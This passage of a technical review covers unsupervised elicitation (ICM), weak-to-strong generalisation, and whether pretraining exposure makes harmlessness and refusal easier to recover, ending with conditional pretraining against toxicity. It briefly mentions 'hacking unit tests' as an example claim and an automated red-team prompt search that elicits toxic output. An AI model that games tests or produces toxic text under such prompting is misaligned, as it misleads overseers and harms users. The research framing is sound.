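Labels can also be predictable without meaning anything. If every claim has the label "true", the model only has to copy. The algorithm therefore also counts contradictions, *I*(*D*). For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

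$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks that a program works) is more harmless than writing correct code.
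4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

This table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic, with α = 50 and natural logarithms. The formula for *I*(*D*) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
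| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row has the intended labels. The labels in the second row also follow a single rule, but it reverses the usual meaning of "harmless", so they are harder for the model to predict. The labels in the third row follow no rule.

The last row has the best score even though it contains two contradictions, because the penalty is too small at this α. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem. Maximising *U* alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

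1. Give a few claims (eight, for example) random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest *U*.
4. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, keep it with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search.

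Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Starting with no labels left the model near chance, and starting with random labels on every claim often trapped the search. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data.

### What the model recovered

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca and the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the task was to judge whether a solution was correct. For the Alpaca dataset, which contains pairs of assistant answers, the task was to judge which answer was "more helpful and harmless". The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, except in the second column.

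| Task | Base model, no examples | Human-made labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The baseline uses correct labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and labels from one crowdworker per pair for Alpaca. The Alpaca test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore did almost as well as correct labels on truthfulness and maths, and better than ordinary crowdsourced labels on helpfulness and harmlessness.

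ICM also elicited a skill that few people have, reliably inferring an author's gender from writing style. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators picked the man's post about 60% of the time. Llama reached about 80% with ICM, the same as with correct labels. Bloggers often mention their gender or reveal it indirectly, so pretraining text probably contains many implicit labels for it.

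Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes. These labels worked substantially worse than ICM's as prompt examples. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task. Two weak supervisors with equal accuracy could therefore produce quite different PGRs.

One result does favour the hypothesis. Without the rule against contradictions, the search nearly always gave every Alpaca claim the same label, but it rarely did this on TruthfulQA. Perhaps truth is salient enough to outweigh the ease of repeating one label, while helpfulness and harmlessness are not. But the two tasks have different formats, which could also explain the difference.

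### An assistant trained without human labels

The Claude Sonnet 4 experiment used a larger-scale version of ICM, because thousands of long conversations don't fit in a prompt. The team divided 5,000 pairs of answers into groups, fine-tuned the base model on the labels of all but one group, and used it to relabel the remaining group. The only description of the task was that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other.

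The assistant was trained with the resulting reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, and another reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, graded its answers. It scored higher than the assistant trained with human labels on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, so their average scores were about the same. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the work, in which a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model rated a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained this way above its human-supervised counterpart.

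These scores compare ICM with human labels, so they depend on the quality of those labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's labels were better on tasks with clear answers, such as maths. The reward models' results are consistent with this. On two difficult test sets, one for chat and one for maths, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% while most others were near chance. The assistant's relative strength in safety may therefore reflect weaker human labels for safety, rather than harmlessness being more salient than maths. But if the base model had lacked a concept of harmlessness, its own labels should have produced an assistant that did badly on safety.

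### How little guidance is enough

Much of this doesn't require ICM. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting base models with a few randomly labelled examples was alone enough to close 53 to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. The examples show the model the format and the kind of judgement it has to make, even though random labels carry no information about which answers are right.

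On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. On GSM8K, the model reached at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. By this measure, judging which answer is more helpful and harmless needs less guidance than judging mathematics, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

A slightly more complex method, which used the model's answers from one round as examples in the next and removed contradictions between rounds, recovered 83 to 100% of the gap. These results held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The researchers conclude that large training runs probably teach the model something new. The same pattern appeared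 on both GSM8K and Alpaca, so it is not specific to preferences or safety.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels, because it forced any two answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. If a model labelled one obviously false answer correctly, the rule could settle the labels of several others for which the model's predictions were uncertain. When the team ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The main finding still holds because much simpler methods also work, but ICM itself seems less reliable than one would expect from its published scores.

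### Harmlessness compared with the sun

Wen and colleagues designed the poem test to be impossible, and ICM stayed at chance on it because the instruction gave no hint that the sun mattered. But the Alpaca instruction contains the word "harmless", which the model could connect to roughly the judgements that people made.

This counts against the claim that base models lack a concept of harmlessness, but it doesn't show that the concept is as salient as truth. The Alpaca label combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model could do well on it by judging helpfulness alone. In the example Wen and colleagues print, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle, a request that hardly involves harm. Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also trained on text written after 2022, so they may have learned the concept from AI assistants' answers. A cleaner test would use pairs of responses that differ only in harmlessness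 and a base model from before ChatGPT.

A company's refusal policy falls between these two cases. The word "harmless" might be enough to bring out the obvious refusals, but not the policy's finer distinctions. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to supply a task description or a written constitution.

The description may also have to specify whose values the model should use. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer the views of a given persona, on the assumption that a person's position on one issue constrains their position on related ones. If that is right, a base model contains many coherent sets of values, and coherence alone won't pick out the one a developer wants.

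### When another concept is more salient

In the standard benchmarks, the intended concept tends to be the most salient one, about half the labels are true, and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. They used prompts and linear probes on Llama 3.1, but did not test ICM itself, fine-tuning, or weak-to-strong training.

Several of the probes use pairs of prompts that give opposite answers to the same question. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the activations along which the two answers get confident, opposite scores. A simpler probe uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the two answers differ most. An easy-to-hard probe is trained on correct labels for a much easier task, here deciding which of two numbers is larger.

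In the first experiment, each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with this cue, which people often treat as a sign of correctness. By comparison, changing the punctuation of a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

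More natural competing concepts also misled most methods. These were political leaning in the politicians' statements and toxicity in the news comments when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. The table shows how the main methods performed across the experiments.

| Method | Main failures | Where it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the model's own earlier answers | Followed political leaning; marked all liberal statements as correct | Was not drawn to toxicity |
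| CCS | Followed political leaning and toxicity; separated maths from politics | Coped with training sets of only wrong solutions |
| PCA probe | Followed political leaning and toxicity | Coped with training sets of only wrong solutions |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Followed political leaning and toxicity | Detected malicious commands with the larger model |
| Combination of many PCA probes | Followed toxicity | Avoided political leaning |

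The second challenge was unbalanced data. CCS and PCA probes got significantly worse on maths when all the training solutions were correct, but not when all were wrong. The more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

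Label-free methods did badly on the commands even when the training set was balanced. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length. Together with the toxicity result, this suggests that the salience of harm depends heavily on the kind of harm. People on the web often respond to insults but seldom comment on a suspicious sequence of commands.

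The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured this by comparing the variance of the maths scores, *G*, with that of an equal mixture of both kinds of score, *X*:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

This measure is 50% when the scores for opinions and maths have the same distribution, and approaches 100% when the opinions all score similarly and close to the maths average. Every method that lacked the correct labels stayed below 60%, including some that judged the maths well. This matters for harmlessness because people disagree about many questions of harm. A label-free method might confidently apply one political outlook to all of them, and nobody would see the mistake in its scores without correct labels.

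### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory of why label-free methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of labels by revealing them one at a time, so that the model predicts each label from the earlier ones:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 p\left(y_n \mid x_n, (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{n-1}, y_{n-1})\right)$$

ICM uses all the other labels instead of only the earlier ones, which takes more compute. If the order of the claims makes no difference (only roughly true for real models), χ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, and −χ is the number of bits needed to describe it. Voita and Titov measured a similar quantity for labels that a researcher had already chosen. A label-free method searches for the labels that need the fewest bits, so its choice shows what is salient.

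The most probable set of answers doesn't have to contain the most popular answer to each question. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% use mustard or another sauce on burgers, and ketchup or another sauce on chips, with all four combinations equally common. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food (30%, against 35% for each alternative), but mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, at 30% compared with 17.5% for each of the others. Accurate answers could form the most probable set in the same way if people who reject one myth tend to reject others.

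The theory treats coherence as a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated rules so that a model doesn't simply memorise its training labels. Given *N* correctly labelled examples, it chooses the rule with the highest value of

$$\text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Suppose that a general notion of harm costs 20 bits under a base model, while a company's detailed policy costs 200. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the penalties are about 0.15 and 0.45, so the policy has to fit the labels 30 percentage points better to win. With 100,000 labels, 3 points are enough. These costs are invented, but they show how a concept that is expensive under the pretrained model may need many more labels.

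The paper proves that the best prior for this purpose is the one closest to the process that generated the data, but only in the sense that it maximises a lower bound on accuracy in unusually bad cases. It argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available. The researchers have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation, and they only conjecture why it works without labelled examples.

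One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. The paper replies that pretraining already disfavors such sets of beliefs because they contradict so much else in the corpus. That seems right for a myth that conflicts with many well-known facts, but it is less convincing for an error that conflicts with little else, since Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for truth over an equally common false rule. Coherence also can't settle questions of value, where liberal and conservative answers may each be consistent.

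Pushing a model too far towards coherence can also reduce accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, a one-billion-parameter Llama model revised its answers to maths problems over 40 rounds. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% by the end, but the best round in each run averaged 46%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall when models learn from rewards based on their own signals, such as confidence. This training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favours, so it helps only where the model's initial confidence matches correctness.

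*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* suggests that developers who want aligned behaviour rather than truth could start from a model already trained on safety data. Such a model would need more bits to encode harmful answers, which would probably make harmlessness easier to elicit. However, harmlessness would be more salient because of the added training, not ordinary web text.

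## Testing whether exposure in pretraining predicts recovery

If added safety data makes harmlessness easier to elicit, it does so by changing what the model has learned before it sees any weak labels. The hypothesis is that ordinary web text does the same for sentiment and truth. Theorists have worked out how this earlier learning could help a student model, but nobody seems to have tested whether how much it helps depends on how often a concept appears in the corpus.

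### Why a good start lets a student outgrow its supervisor

In the theoretical model of Yao and colleagues, the student starts near **v**, the direction that pretraining supplies, and training on weak labels gradually turns its own direction, **w**. The correct information in the labels pulls **w** towards the task's true direction, **v**\*, while the supervisor's systematic errors push it elsewhere. Close enough to **v**\*, the two effects satisfy

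$$\langle \nabla L(\mathbf{w}),\, \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{v}^* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{v}^*\rVert^2 - \phi\,\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{v}^*\rVert$$

where *L* is the loss on the weak labels, μ is the strength of the pull and φ limits the size of the push. When the right side is positive, a small training step tends to bring the student closer to **v**\*. This is the case until the distance shrinks to φ/μ, where the errors can cancel the pull. With invented values of φ = 0.3 and μ = 1, progress would stop at a distance of about 0.3. A supervisor at an angle of 60° to **v**\* is at a distance of 1, so the student would end up well ahead of it.

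A randomly initialized student starts almost perpendicular to **v**\*. If the concept is hard, the labels then contain only a weak signal about which way to turn, and the noise in individual examples overwhelms it even when the labels are correct.

Yao and colleagues simulated this in 200 dimensions with a supervisor at 60° to **v**\*. A student that started at 84° never beat the supervisor, while students that started at 46° and 26° did. Those two successes are less impressive because both students started closer to the target than the supervisor was. In a more convincing simulation, the student started at about 66°, farther from the target than its supervisor, and still overtook it when the learning rate was right. Training for too long slowly brought the students back towards the supervisor's errors.

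The simulations also varied λ, the strength of **v** in the pretraining data, separately from ρ, the match between **v** and **v**\*. Raising λ was not enough for the student to recover when ρ was 0.1, nor was raising ρ when λ was 0.05. If λ roughly corresponds to a concept's prevalence, a common concept should help only when text connects it to the judgement in question. The word "sun" in the poem experiment lacked that connection.

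A student may be able to outperform its supervisor without pretraining. Yao and colleagues cite four theoretical papers in which a randomly initialised student does so through greater capacity, early stopping or regularisation. They argue that language models outperform their supervisors reliably because they are pretrained.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, study the labelled examples instead of the starting point. They assume that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both the weak supervisor and the strong student can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. They also assume that the supervisor makes far fewer mistakes when an easy pattern is present. For instance, a review might sarcastically call a film a masterpiece and also call it dull. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of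 "dull", and the student can learn from the same review to recognise sarcasm. If the student treats similar examples alike, it can then correctly classify sarcastic reviews that contain no word like "dull".

Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both the easy and the hard pattern. In a synthetic test, students trained on very few of these examples struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes got worse at the easy one. As the share rose, their accuracy improved sharply and approached the ceiling. Overlap density is a property of the labelled dataset, so two equally common concepts could have very different PGRs. Pretraining still matters in this account because it affects which patterns the student can use.

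In the proof by Awano and Suzuki, the student starts in a small subspace instead of near a single direction. They assume that the true reward is a sum of separate tasks, that the strong model already has a group of neurons for each, and that the supervisor has almost the right direction for one of them. They also assume that nearly all the training inputs fall inside that task's subspace, because the strong model generates them. If a rarer concept left a subspace with four times as many dimensions, the student would need about eight times as many examples by their formula. The student also keeps its other skills if those have enough neurons. The proof explains how a student can learn quickly from weak labels, but not how it surpasses its supervisor on that task, because the guaranteed error is no lower than the supervisor's.

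### Weak supervision at hundreds of checkpoints

Yao and colleagues also tested real models, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint on 4,000 examples labelled by a much smaller model, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B, using five random seeds. One task was to choose the more harmless of two answers from the CAI-Harmless dataset. The other was to choose the more helpful answer in single-turn conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

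On the helpfulness data, students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. With later checkpoints, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was the same for harmlessness and for OLMo. Pythia's checkpoints are closely spaced early in training, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of it.

The harmlessness result is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, contains almost no assistant dialogue, yet the student learned to judge harmlessness better than its supervisor. However, judging whether an answer is harmless is different from refusing a harmful request. The study also measured accuracy rather than PGR, so it can't show whether harmlessness lagged behind helpfulness.

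Yao and colleagues then compared the students' accuracy with that of linear probes fitted to the same checkpoints. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for. The probe comparison covers the first 50 checkpoints.

| Model and task | *R*² with probe accuracy | *R*² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
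| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Except for OLMo on helpfulness, student accuracy tracked probe accuracy more closely than the model's general ability to predict text. This fits the second link of the hypothesis, in which salience shapes what weak labels recover. But some of the correlation may come from the setup. Yao and colleagues describe the students as fine-tuned, yet report their accuracy with a linear classifier on a frozen network. If the network stayed frozen throughout, each student was a linear probe trained on worse labels, and we would expect it to improve whenever an ordinary probe did.

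The study also can't isolate the effect of prevalence, because a later checkpoint has processed more text about harm and more text about everything else, in roughly the same proportions. Over the same training run, Pythia-6.9B went from completing almost no facts to completing most of them. Any two abilities that improve during training will be correlated across checkpoints, whether or not one depends on the other.

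Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints would remove the shared trend, but exposure to harm would still increase together with exposure to everything else. To separate the two kinds of exposure, researchers need either one model and many concepts that differ in how common they are in its pretraining text, or several models that differ only in how common one concept is in theirs.

### The closest published test

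No published study appears to have compared PGR with corpus counts across many concepts. The nearest is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which uses correct labels instead of weak ones. Mehri and Schütze took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on examples such as Paris paired with "crab", without explaining the rule, and asked it for Munich's animal.

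A model can answer correctly only if it connects the new labels to something it already knows. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's activations. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy predicted how well the new labels generalised, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models. The model's ability to state the original answers was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74).

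They also counted how often the subjects' names occur in Dolma. Controlling for these counts barely changed the correlations, which were still 0.85 to 0.91. Adding controls for recall, the number of answers and the number of training subjects lowered them to 0.70 to 0.82. So a relation's readability matters for reasons that the frequency of names doesn't capture. This supports the second link but leaves the first open. Merullo and colleagues found that linearity depended on how often subjects and objects occur together, which is a better measure of exposure to a relation than the frequency of names alone.

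The experiment would be easy to adapt to weak supervision. A small model could guess each place's continent and label the place with the matching animal, and the student would train on those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers could also assign an animal to each kind of harm, such as fraud or stalking, and test whether the student grouped new requests correctly. Because the labels are arbitrary, the student couldn't succeed just by having seen the word "harmful" in similar contexts.

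Other recent results suggest that frequency alone may be a poor predictor. *LECAT* (2026) correlated statistics from the pretraining corpora of Pythia and OLMo-3 models with how well the models learned features of categories. The correlations were weak, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Models tended to learn a feature less well when the corpus contained more exceptions to it or more plain repetitions of it. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), a model trained to detect metaphorical verbs had an F1 score of 0.672 on verbs absent from its fine-tuning data, compared with 0.500 for a random baseline. Its performance on these verbs did not rise with their frequency. But a verb's total frequency is a poor guide to how often people use it metaphorically, so this result is weak evidence about exposure to the concept of metaphor.

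### A regression across concepts

The first version of the missing test needs an open base model with a public corpus and no instruction data, such as Pythia. Researchers would measure each concept's prevalence in the corpus, run the same weak-to-strong experiment for every concept, and see whether prevalence predicts PGR.

Counting words won't work for most of these concepts. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) recommends comparing numerical representations of meaning instead, which can match "metro" with "subway". It also cites earlier research showing that text mentions green bananas more often than yellow ones, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. People probably leave widely known norms unwritten too.

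A better definition of prevalence would be the number of documents per million that contain an implicit label. For toxicity, a document would count if it contained a comment and a later sign that readers found the comment abusive. For refusal, it would count if it contained a request and a reply that either declined or complied. Researchers could use semantic search to find likely documents and have annotators check a sample of them. The annotators would also need to check a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate how many the search had missed.

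The choice of tasks should separate prevalence from safety, which the hypothesis tends to run together.

| | Often labelled in text | Rarely labelled in text |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sentiment, topic, common facts | Rare facts |
| Safety | Toxicity, threats | Assistant refusal, malicious computer commands |

Toxicity and refusal are both safety traits but differ in how prevalent they are in pretraining text, as do common and rare facts, which don't involve safety. If exposure explains PGR, then PGR should differ mainly between the more and less prevalent items. A difference between safety traits and facts of similar prevalence would suggest that something else about safety traits makes them hard to recover.

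The regression could take the form

$$\text{PGR}_c = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log_{10} n_c + \beta_2 G_c + \beta_3 E_c + \beta_4 Z_c + \varepsilon_c$$

where *n*_c is the prevalence of concept *c*, *G*_c is the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, *E*_c is the supervisor's error rate and *Z*_c is the strong model's zero-shot accuracy. The last term, ε_c, is whatever these leave unexplained. The logarithm follows the pattern that Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia. Suppose that β₁ is 0.1, and that one document in 1,000 labels toxicity but only one in 100,000 labels refusal. Exposure would then account for a difference of 0.2 in PGR. (All of these values are invented.)

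If frequent exposure makes a concept salient, it should also raise zero-shot accuracy, so controlling for zero-shot accuracy would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. They should therefore run the regression with and without this control. Without it, β₁ measures the whole association between exposure and recovery, while adding it shows whether exposure predicts recovery beyond what zero-shot accuracy already predicts.

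The supervisor poses a similar problem, because a small model pretrained on the same text will also do better on common concepts. Researchers could vary the number of correct labels used to train each supervisor so that accuracy is the same on every task, perhaps 75%. Equal accuracy would not make the supervisors' mistakes equally easy to copy, so it would also help to control for each dataset's overlap density.

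Tasks with small gaps should also count for less, because their PGR is erratic. Weighting each task by the square of its gap would give a task with a 20-point gap 100 times as much weight as one with a 2-point gap. Small gaps are especially a concern with very rare facts, because if neither model knows them, there may be almost no gap to recover. The test should therefore use rare facts that the large model often knows and the small one doesn't.

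Researchers would need about 85 concepts to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability at the usual significance threshold. They could draw these from the 1,200 concepts that Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. In that study, one model labeled texts according to a prompt and another inferred the prompt from the labels. Salience could also be measured without a weak supervisor, by how well the inferred prompt reproduces the first model's labels on new texts.

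Their results suggest another possible confounder. Concepts tied to identity and awareness of social groups seemed the hardest to convey between models, even as models improved. People often agreed on these concepts, so subjective labels alone don't explain the difficulty. Some kinds of abuse depend on the same awareness, so they might have a low PGR however common they are in the corpus.

### Changing the dose of one concept

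Even a well-designed regression compares concepts that differ in many ways besides how often they appear in pretraining text. A stronger test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about one concept, then train them all on the same weak labels.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) have already done the pretraining half of this test for toxicity. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up 0 to 25% of the mix. Toxicity detection improved consistently as that share rose. Linear probes were more accurate on average on the 25% model than on the model trained only on C4, by 0.67 to 1.18 points (95% confidence interval). The improvement was larger among the most accurate parts of the network. The base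 models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose, but the researchers found this toxicity easier to suppress by steering the activations.

The experiment by Li and colleagues supports the first link of the hypothesis, and it is better evidence than a correlation across existing models. But the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall. Besides toxicity, 4chan adds slang, arguments and informal writing. The experiment used no weak supervisor, so it doesn't test the second link.

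A full experiment on refusal could go as follows.

1. Start with a corpus from before ChatGPT and remove as many dialogues containing refusals as a classifier can find.
2. Train models in which refusal dialogues make up 0, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of 20 billion tokens. The highest dose is 200 million tokens.
3. Fill the rest of the 1% with dialogues in which an assistant answers harmless requests, so that every model sees the same amount of text and the same format.
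4. Before any weak supervision, measure how salient refusal is in each model, for example by its excess description length relative to a competing concept.
5. Give every model the same file of weak labels from one separately trained supervisor, and measure the student and its ceiling.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with a rare capability, such as applying an obscure classification scheme, at the same doses. If recovery varies with dose in the same way for both concepts, prevalence would explain the lag in safety traits without a safety-specific cause. Each of Li and colleagues' runs took less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or at most 192 GPU-hours. Testing two concepts, with five doses per concept and three random seeds per dose, would take 30 runs, or up to 5,760 GPU-hours at that size.

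Performance gap recovered (PGR) alone could miss a real effect, because more exposure in pretraining may also raise the ceiling. Suppose a supervisor scores 70%, its student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, which gives a PGR of 0.4. If more exposure raises the student to 80% and the ceiling to 95%, PGR is still 0.4 even though the student has improved. The researchers should therefore report raw accuracy as well.

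They would also need to include harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, either unfiltered or with medical content filtered out. When they then taught the models to refuse medical requests, those trained on text filtered token by token generalised better than those trained on unfiltered text.

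The models with less medical text did better at refusing medical questions, although the simplest exposure account predicts that they would do worse. Medical questions may have been unfamiliar enough to these models to be easy to separate from everything else, and a model can refuse a whole subject without any concept of harm. Rathi and Radford point out that earlier studies of toxicity found the opposite, that reducing the amount of toxic text in pretraining made correct refusals harder to elicit. Exposure to a subject and exposure to judgements about harm may therefore have opposite effects on refusal.

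### What each explanation predicts

The last column of this table gives the PGR for refusal with no refusal dialogues in pretraining and with the 1% dose. The numbers are illustrative and show only the direction and rough size of the change we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Toxicity compared with refusal | Common compared with rare facts | Refusal PGR, no dose to highest dose |
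|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure makes a concept salient | Toxicity higher | Common higher | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Only general ability matters | Little difference | Little difference | 0.3 to 0.3 |
| Refusal combines older concepts | Little difference for obvious cases | Common higher | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| The ceiling model learns a company's policy from its labels | Refusal lower, but not against a ceiling trained on few labels | Little difference | 0.2 to 0.2, unless the added dialogues follow the same policy |
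| Overlap density decides | Whichever dataset has more overlap | Whichever dataset has more overlap | 0.3 to 0.3, unless the dose makes new patterns usable |
| Safety traits are hard for another reason | Both lower than facts | Little difference | 0.2 to 0.25 |

The combination account needs a second kind of dose to test it properly. Researchers could leave refusals out of the corpus and vary the amount of older text that labels harm, such as advice columns and safety warnings. If refusal is built from common concepts, this should affect its PGR more than adding refusal dialogues does. If the model needs examples of assistants declining, the reverse should happen. (Training runs that vary documents about AI systems, discussed later, change a third ingredient, the model's idea of the assistant's role.)

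If a higher dose left PGR and student accuracy unchanged, the salience measurement in step 4 would show which link had failed. If refusal had not become more salient, the failure would be in the first link, from text statistics to salience. If refusal had become more salient without helping the student recover it from the weak labels, the result would count against the second link.

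## Tagging, filtering and rewriting pretraining data

Besides adding refusal dialogues, developers can change how a corpus labels harm by tagging the text already in it. An abusive forum thread carries an implicit label only if someone in it objects, but a classifier can mark each abusive sentence. Researchers have tried tagging, deleting and rewriting harmful text, mostly to make models safer rather than to study salience.

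### Conditional pretraining

In conditional pretraining, a model trains on text tagged for some property so that it can later generate text with or without that property. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*.

1. Split each document into segments (sentences, or lines of computer code).
2. Score each segment with an automatic reward function *R*. For toxicity, *R* was minus the probability of toxicity according to Detoxify, a classifier for online comments.
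3. Put a "good" token before each segment that scores above a threshold, and a "bad" token before the rest.
4. Train on all of it by ordinary next-token prediction.
5. To generate text, start from the good token.

For a document with segments *x*¹ to *x*ⁿ and tags *c*¹ to *c*ⁿ, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. The model therefore learns to predict each segment from its tag, and each tag from the text before it.

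In the earlier example with "loved" and "hated", tracking sentiment did not reduce the model's loss on a review with only one slot. A correct tag at the start would reduce the loss on that slot from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Korbak and colleagues also tagged about 99% of segments.

The toxicity threshold in this experiment was 0.00056, so a sentence with even a 0.1% chance of being toxic apparently got the bad token. The tag therefore separated sentences with almost no chance of being toxic from all others, rather than abuse from ordinary writing.

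Korbak and colleagues compared this objective with ordinary training and four alternatives. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text, and repeated the comparison for personal information and for Python code that breaks a style guide.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Imitates it | Most undesirable content |
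| Conditional training | Tags it | Best overall trade-off with capability |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others | Best or second-best at reducing undesirable content, but the largest loss of capability on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large reduction for toxicity, small for the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies its weight in training by *e*^(*R*/β) | Small reduction |
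| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but relative to a learned estimate of the expected score | Small reduction |

Text generated without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The conditional model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, but it was worse at writing working Python programs. Only filtering matched ordinary training on the programming task.

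Reward-weighted regression is weak against toxicity because the model still learns to imitate the most toxic text, only more slowly. With β = 1, the value used for toxicity, a harmless sentence has a weight of 1 and a sentence that is certainly toxic has a weight of *e*⁻¹, or 0.37.

The conditional model also produced less toxic text when another language model wrote prompts to elicit it. After ten rounds of search, the most effective prompt produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the ordinary model and 0.16 in the conditional one. Toxicity was still rising in both models in the last round.

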